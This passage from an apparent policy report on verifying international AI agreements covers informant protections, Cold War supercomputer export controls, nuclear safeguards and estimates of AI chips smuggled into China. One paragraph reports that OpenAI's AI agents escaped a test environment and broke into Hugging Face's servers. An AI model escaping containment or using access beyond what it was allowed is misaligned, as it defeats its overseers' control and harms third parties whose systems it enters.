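To improve these odds, the draft treaty would forbid retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, keep anonymous channels open, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Pasechnik had to wait for a foreign trip to defect, so help leaving the country could matter a great deal.

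Rewarding informants could help too, at least against companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million in 2016, and the informants received $83 million. A secret state project pays no fines, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves, and Scher and colleagues worry that this would look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Wasil and colleagues add that a violator can keep its organization small or block its staff from contacting inspectors.

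A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult insider reporting can be even in an open society. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

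OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

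OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The case is also an imperfect test of whistleblower protection, because the three were not reporting a secret project or a broken treaty. But it shows a problem that the draft treaty would not remove, which is that a company may have a legitimate reason to punish a leak and can give that reason even when it is not the real one. Somebody would have to investigate each dismissal, with access to the confidential material the employee was accused of mishandling.

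Before any such investigation ends, other employees have to decide what is safe to say. In a letter that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) dates to 8 October, the researchers wrote that the communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That fear could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff as a way around employers who block contact with inspectors. If the interviews included everyone, an employer also could not identify an informant just by checking who had spoken to an inspector.

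## Past attempts to watch supercomputers and weapons programmes

Governments have more experience tracking machines and materials than tracking researchers. The closest precedent for monitoring AI chips is the long effort by the United States and its allies to keep powerful computers away from hostile weapons designers. In 1949 they set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country.

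These controls worked well at first. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) says the controls worked because early supercomputers were large, manufacturers built very few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help long after the sale.

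When Japanese firms began to compete, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports, at first by keeping a list of the ten or so fastest machines. Conditions of sale came to depend on the buyer's country. Britain and France faced minimal requirements, while riskier buyers might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could use the machine, and software that logged its activity for review. Current proposals for monitoring AI data centres include similar measures.

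### A threshold that kept moving

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware specifications, mainly the number of operations its processors could do each second and the length of the numbers they worked on. The rating did not account for software. It measured speed, whereas a compute threshold in FLOP limits the total work done in a training run.

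The first threshold, 195 MTOPS, lasted less than three years. In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers by risk and set two thresholds for the third tier, which included Russia, China and India. The table compares the thresholds with the performance of more ordinary hardware.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | Ordinary hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | 195 | Some engineers' workstations exceeded this by 1993 |
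| February 1994 | 1,500 | Machines of 4,000–5,000 were too common to control by mid-1995, according to Goodman and colleagues |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers (third tier) | A good desktop PC reached about 400 in 1998 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (third tier) | One new processor reached about 6,100, and clusters of ordinary computers 70,000 |

In January 2002 the threshold for countries such as China and Russia rose again, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office). The threshold had risen almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. Although the units do not convert exactly, a single H100 chip is thousands of times faster than the 2002 limit.

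### When a machine is scarce enough to control

Goodman and colleagues argued that supercomputer controls make sense only under three conditions. Some important military work must be impossible, or much worse, without a powerful computer. Hostile countries must have the skills to do that work. The computers must also have features that make it possible to control them. Controls therefore stop working once computers powerful enough for that work become too common to track.

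To apply this test, they looked for two performance levels. The lower level was the performance of the most powerful computer that nobody could realistically control. They judged whether a computer could be controlled by its size, price and ease of upgrading, how many the makers had sold, and whether they sold through dealers. A model usually became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when the first buyers began to replace it and the makers lost track of the old machines. The upper level was the least computing power that was enough for some important military job. A sensible threshold had to lie between the two.

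In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, still below what some military uses required. One group of weapons research tasks started at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, including detailed weather forecasts and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at around 10,000. But they expected the lower level to reach 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Better programs were also reducing the computing power needed for a given job, so controls would remain useful only if new military tasks that required faster machines kept appearing. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

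GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the 1995 study offered no real evidence that these machines were uncontrollable. American firms dominated the world market, their Japanese and German rivals worked under similar export rules, and China, India and Russia could build only a few weaker machines of their own. GAO therefore doubted that third-tier countries could easily buy such computers elsewhere. The criticism of the study's evidence was fair, but it did not fully answer the argument, because Goodman and colleagues were also worried about American machines that changed hands after the first sale, which rules on foreign competitors do not cover.

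Two years later GAO itself called the system ineffective, for a different reason. Buyers could connect ordinary, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold, and that a research centre in India had built its own. The difficulty of running a cluster slowed buyers down but did not stop them. Scientists at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule the work and move the data by hand.

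MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The Commerce Department's technical advisers examined three replacements, but none solved the problem of clusters.

Any rule that applies to each AI chip separately would have the same weakness. A limit on the total FLOP of a training run avoids it by counting the work of every chip in the cluster. But officials must then find out which chips are working together.

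### Visits after delivery

The 1996 reform left exporters to work out whether a buyer was military and whether the sale needed a licence. In two years, licences approved fell from 395 to 42, while exports of powerful computers rose from about 300 a year to more than 3,300. Some firms recorded a dealer as the final user. Exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

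Congress responded with a law that took effect in 1998. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third tier. The department then had to check every such machine after delivery, an early form of end-use check called "post-shipment verification".

The visits could confirm that a computer was in the right place, but not how its owner used it. Government laboratory experts told GAO that a computer's use was easy to hide, and the visiting officials had no special training in computers. Experts could have examined a machine's internal records, but this would have been expensive and intrusive. Some licences let American officials inspect a machine at short notice or monitor it remotely. Commerce officials told GAO that they had done neither, and that they no longer reviewed computer logs.

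Access was another problem. China refused all visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to allow them. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves and passed on the results.

In the first year, officials completed checks on 104 of 390 computers, or 27 per cent, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The law set no deadline. The Commerce Department reported that all 104 checks were favourable, but another check, still unfinished, had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. If nine of the 390 computers had been diverted, checking 104 at random would have given officials about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one. But almost two thirds of the 286 unchecked computers were in China, which had only just agreed to visits, so the favourable results are weak evidence about the rest.

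The main difficulty was access, since a small team could visit 390 computers in a year if their owners let it in. A government has the legal power to enter AI data centres on its own territory, but to check exported chips it depends on the host country's cooperation, as American officials did.

### Nuclear safeguards and the Iraqi failure

Inspectors of nuclear material have much stronger rights. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how well such systems had worked. (Baker later led the six-layer proposal for AI.)

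A country first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and IAEA inspectors check those accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material between visits.

IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb may need much less. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection, and it times its visits so that inspectors would notice a theft before anyone could finish a weapon.

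Nuclear safeguards have worked at declared sites. Baker found no case in which a country tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under full safeguards. Safeguards have also exposed false statements, as when early inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

The system did not look for undeclared sites, and Iraq exploited this by running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared facilities. It hid the programme behind lawful civilian work, as Biopreparat had done. Inspectors missed it, and the outside world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities that the original system did not detect.

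The negotiators of the original safeguards had left this gap partly on purpose. They thought most countries could not build a complete nuclear industry in secret, and that intelligence agencies would report any that tried. They also believed no government would let inspectors search wherever they liked. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, compared Iraq's effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety.

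The remedy was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA completed in 1997. Countries that accept it must also report uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any place in the country at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles. If the host says it cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

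Inspectors still need to know where to look. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret facilities, it acted mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the UN Security Council had given inspectors special powers after the war. Declarations help even when they are false, because a government that has to give details can contradict itself. Syria said it had bought a mineral called barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid.

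Baker reports no known major failure under the Additional Protocol, but the protocol has had little testing. By 2023, Iran was the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while the protocol applied to it. The IAEA found undeclared nuclear activity there, but not the details. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol for undeclared material or activities. Some violations may also remain secret.

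### What the inspections cost

The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, less than 0.5% of the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. It carried out roughly 2,900 inspections a year just before and during the pandemic. At that rate, inspectors could visit each of 1,200 AI data centres more than twice a year, but would need about four years to visit 12,000.

Interrupting a facility's work for inspections probably costs more than employing the inspectors. Baker assumes that each nuclear power plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, which comes to 0.002 per cent of the world's economic output, or around $2 billion. Data centres would face the same problem. If the owners of the New Carlisle data centre have to earn back its $35 billion cost in five years, shutting it down completely for a day costs them about $19 million.

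But inspectors would not have to stop a whole data centre. Baker supposes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and even with very pessimistic assumptions about the size of the industry, he estimates that the lost output would be only about three times the nuclear figure. With 22 million chips in the world, his formula implies that inspectors would need only about 5,000 random checks a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation that uses 10,000 chips all year. By comparison, he estimates that the IAEA examines around 140,000 items a year. These rough calculations assume that inspectors have a complete list of chips and a reliable way to check each one, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle to inspecting large declared sites.

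### How AI chips compare

| | Supercomputers in the late 1990s | Nuclear material | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of items | About 4,000 American exports in 21 months | About 700 facilities under safeguards | About 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Makers | A few firms, but many makers of ordinary computers | Mines and plants in many countries | Five main designers, with most advanced production at TSMC |
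| Visibility | Poor once clusters could replace single machines | Radiation and tell-tale particles | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Civilian use | Widespread | Mainly electricity | Widespread |
| Obsolescence | Hard to control after about two years | Hardly any | Faster chips every year, but old ones stay useful for a while |
| One missed violation | Somewhat better weapons research | Possibly a bomb | Disputed, possibly a dangerous model that others can copy |

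AI chips are most like supercomputers in being commercial goods that improve quickly and pass through dealers. An inspector can also find either one without learning what it computes. But in 2000 anyone could build a cluster from mass-market processors, while advanced AI chips still come from a very narrow supply chain.

Individual AI chips fail the test of Goodman and colleagues because there are far too many of them. GAO noted that the 1995 study expected tracking to become difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. The test is more useful for whole clusters. Few organizations could assemble the 145,000 H100s needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days, so an AI ability that takes that much computing is still controllable. An ability that takes 2,900 chips is much harder to control, because the smaller owners outside China together hold enough chips for almost 1,600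 clusters of that size.

The stakes were also lower with supercomputers. A 1998 US Department of Energy study found that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if China could no longer test weapons. Russia already had plenty of test data, and a country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. One smuggled machine could therefore speed up a weapons programme but would rarely decide whether it succeeded. If a single AI project could be catastrophic, monitoring would have to fail much less often than these controls did.

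Nuclear safeguards are a better model for that purpose, and AI has the advantage that chip factories are fewer and easier to identify than uranium sources. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet monitors lived beside the other country's missile factories and checked every outgoing object large enough to hold a banned missile. Baker sketches a hypothetical system with similar monitoring at advanced chip factories to show that proven methods could track chips, but he does not propose it as policy. Such monitoring might be expensive. American and Russian negotiators later dropped it for missile factories, reportedly because it cost a lot and achieved little.

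The nuclear comparison is weaker once the chips are in use. Enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters particles that inspectors can find, but a forbidden training run leaves no such residue. A nuclear inspector can also learn a lot by weighing a container, while an AI inspector who has counted every chip still has to examine software and data. Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI agreements, but only if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

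He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand, because the strongest nuclear monitoring systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its inspections to all declared facilities, and gained wide powers to look for secret ones only after Iraq's hidden weapons programme was discovered. An early start would give inspectors experience and help governments get used to inspections.

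Waiting for a failure before closing gaps in monitoring would be much riskier with AI. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol, and many countries had still not adopted it by 2023. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stayed the same in those six years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 700-fold in six years.

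## What chip smuggling shows about evasion

Since October 2022 companies have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to China, under a rule that directly succeeds the supercomputer controls of the 1990s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces it. No other programme has tried to control where so much computing power goes, so its record is the best evidence available on how people evade such controls and how often investigators catch them.

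The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. China had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by then. Washington dropped the H20 restriction three months later, but China then began restricting imports of the chip. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), new rules of 16 November 2026 require a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and bar Chinese customers from renting large numbers of chips they are not allowed to buy.

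Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers were moving relatively few chips but expected larger schemes. Epoch AI recounts that by the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 dealers offering banned chips, and one dealer had told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Dealers can advertise because selling the chips is legal in China, where they sell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

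The way companies sell AI chips also makes diversion easier. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Somebody can divert it at each sale. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, so American police rarely have a chance to stop a shipment.

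### How many chips reached China

By the end of 2025, indictments and press investigations had alleged that about 157,000 chips were diverted, according to Epoch AI. Those chips have the computing power of 282,000 H100s, around a quarter of what China had bought lawfully or made itself. Nearly nine tenths of that alleged computing power comes from two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), so the reliability of the total depends mostly on those allegations.

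Epoch AI then estimated the true total in two ways. Its diversion model starts with the alleged cases and discounts them, because some claims may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of all diversion that investigators and journalists detect. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

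The resale model is based on sales inside China and multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger dealers during the H20 ban, because one reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those few months. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scaled up the result to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

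Averaging the two models, with more weight on the diversion model, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and at the upper end more than half. The combined interval is narrower than either model's own, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. Both models draw partly on the same newspaper investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

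Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist estimated the 2024 total for CNAS, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. (Medians for single years do not add up exactly to the median for both.)

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
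| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years, chips | The two combined: 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

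Epoch AI's total is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 per cent higher in H100-equivalents. About half of the difference in H100-equivalents therefore comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell models, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. The broad agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same CNAS work.

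### The guess behind the total

Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg, and says it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent of it is under water. The arithmetic is simple:

total smuggled = detected smuggling ÷ detection rate.

Epoch AI's diversion median of 530,000 and its central detection rate of about 25 per cent imply that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. If that number stays fixed, the total depends on the detection rate as follows:

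| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Epoch AI gives its assumed range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The note probably describes the actual model, because it gives the median as 24.5 per cent. Elsewhere in the model, Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions, a kind of lopsided bell curve whose median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. That works out to 24.5 for 10 and 60, and 28 for 10 and 80. The discrepancy matters little for anyone worried about a large hidden stock, since that depends on the lower end of the range, which is 10 per cent in both versions.

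Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its central value partly on research into tax evasion, of which about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, of which 33 per cent is. It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments. The resale model provides a rough check because it doesn't use a detection rate. If its median of 700,000 is right, the 130,000 from known cases would be about 19 per cent of the total. That is close to Epoch AI's guess, but the resale model's interval implies a range of 6 to 57 per cent.

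### Dummy servers and a guilty plea

The largest case became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors do not name the company, but Liaw co-founded Supermicro.

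Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and sent most of them to China. They specify how much went to China only for about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025, when the shipments were allegedly worth at least $510 million. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is around 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days if one buyer had put them all in one cluster.

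The defendants allegedly got past the sellers' own checks by placing thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas, where the buyer claimed to keep its purchases. The server maker audited one of these places, a warehouse, in August 2025, when the real machines were already in China, according to prosecutors. The defendants then allegedly used some of the same dummies to prepare for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker setting up the dummies.

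Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). His plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or whether Liaw took part. Liaw is awaiting trial and denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang is a fugitive.

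Guilty pleas support few of the quantities in the smuggling estimates. One exception on Epoch AI's list is a case involving 1,776 H100s, which a plea deal indicates reached China. New cases keep appearing. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes charges against two Americans and a Hong Kong national over servers that probably also came from Supermicro. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Among the diversion cases that Epoch AI listed in April, only the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases were larger by value.

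### Megaspeed's missing chips

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment containing about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as allegedly diverted or missing, but its model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having gone to China. Some could have been in transit or in storage.

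Megaspeed looked unusual from the start. Chris McGuire, who analysed the case for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singaporean company took it over. Three weeks earlier, the United States had blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers could send it the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

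Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A manufacturer can refuse to sell to a suspicious buyer, but it has much less control over what its other customers do with their chips.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected Megaspeed with the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, writes that this appears to be the first time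 US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling. The three defendants are Shao, Liaw and Chang. Shao is also a fugitive, and no court has tested the claims about Megaspeed.

The new indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI's total counts some servers twice. In April Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies with separate suppliers. If some servers belong to both cases, the total for the known allegations is below 282,000 H100-equivalents and could be as low as about 171,000. But if Shao's orders never appeared in Megaspeed's import records, no servers were counted twice, and Megaspeed obtained more hardware than Bloomberg's figures suggest.

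### What trade records show

Kondi, working for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smuggled chips without relying on prosecutors or informants. She searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. In Southeast Asian trade data, she found another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. She also found that Megaspeed has a network of owners who may have ties to China.

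These findings confirm several years of diversion using a different kind of evidence, but the records capture little of it. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips. Adding the 56 gives roughly one chip for every 900 in Epoch AI's estimate. Kondi says her figures almost certainly understate the true volume, since she counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. An authority that relied on such records would have known that smuggling was happening but would have had almost no idea how much.

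### What Nvidia's chief told the Senate

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

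If prosecutors are right about Supermicro, Huang made his denial around the end of the three weeks in which $510 million worth of servers went to China. He testified that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025, so he may have believed what he said in May. But several newspapers had published evidence of diversion in 2024, so the denial was wrong whatever he knew about Nvidia's own customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further, saying at the hearing that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

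Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, although Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect its shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The new indictment, which came five days later, does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, which would show what Nvidia had been told.

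Huang said the chips had probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That is plausible, and it is a serious problem for any system that depends on the manufacturer to know where its chips are. The manufacturer also has little commercial reason to investigate buyers who pay. Huang had a personal conflict in this case as well, because he had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang (no relation), and continued it after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Some US officials believe she had links to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not think she was a spy and denied giving her sensitive information.

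### Small for the world, large for China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to 22 million H100s. Its upper bound is 7 per cent. These percentages make the export controls look more effective than they are, because five American companies own 71 per cent of the stock and have little reason to sell chips to smugglers. Ownership data probably lists most smuggled chips under smaller owners, who had about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. If so, the median estimate implies that roughly one in seven of the chips listed under those owners was in China.

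Investigators also eventually exposed some large schemes, which counts in the controls' favor, but nobody knows how many they missed, and exposure took a long time. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and the first charges came almost two and a half years later. The first official allegation about Megaspeed came about three years after Nvidia certified the company. Before the Supermicro charges, a developer could have completed eight consecutive 100-day training runs. BIS had stopped shipments to the buyer in that case well before the indictment, but much of the hardware had allegedly gone by then.

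The United States never really tried to track each AI chip, so the smuggling doesn't show that tracking is impossible. It had no chip registry and no routine way to check a chip's location, so BIS had to rely on licences, tips, intelligence and occasional end-use checks. China also had no duty to help. Under an agreement it had signed, its police could close the dealers who now trade openly. But the smugglers in these cases were mostly businesspeople looking for profit. A government that decided to break such an agreement could spend far more and order its own police to ignore violations.

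The smuggling record shows fairly clearly that paperwork and declarations by buyers are not enough. In the alleged schemes, companies that looked like legitimate customers satisfied sellers with false documents for long periods.

### Why a ban needs a much smaller leak

Feldgoise thinks it would be impossible to prevent smuggling completely, and says enforcement aims to break up large smuggling rings and reduce future diversion. That is a sensible aim for a policy meant to slow a rival, because every chip that doesn't reach China leaves its developers with less computing power. The controls can therefore help even if many chips get through. Including smuggled chips, China had around 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Google alone had about 5 million.

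A ban on dangerous training runs, by contrast, fails if even one project gets enough chips. The table shows how many simultaneous 100-day training runs would still have been possible if better enforcement had stopped part of the 660,000 H100-equivalents.

| Share of smuggling stopped | H100-equivalents that still get through | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 660,000 | 2,300 | 230 |
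| 90% | 66,000 | 230 | 23 |
| 99% | 6,600 | 23 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 660 | 2 | 0 |

Stopping 99 per cent of the smuggling would be a major success for export controls, but the remaining chips would still be enough for two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. About 290 H100s running for 100 days would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and a single ordinary order on the Chinese black market in 2024 was that size.

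The table overstates the danger in one respect. Smuggled chips end up with many buyers, and a developer would have to bring enough chips together and find power for them. That is a serious obstacle to the largest runs, but not to a run on 290 or 2,900 chips.

Enforcers of a ban would also have to find the chips smuggled before it began. Epoch AI's lower and upper estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for nine training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. A new registry would omit any of these chips that their owners did not declare. The Chinese government could find them much more easily than BIS, since the buyers and many of the dealers are on its territory. The ban would therefore depend from the start on how hard China was willing to look.

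## Tests of location checks and inspections

The smuggling schemes lasted as long as they did partly because nobody could easily find out where an exported chip was. One remedy is for the chip to answer a signal in a way that shows roughly where it is, and another is for a person to go and look. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the two in October 2026. Nvidia already uses signal-based checks on some of its chips, and a bill before Congress would require exporters to adopt either these checks or inspections, or possibly something weaker.

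### What a reply time proves

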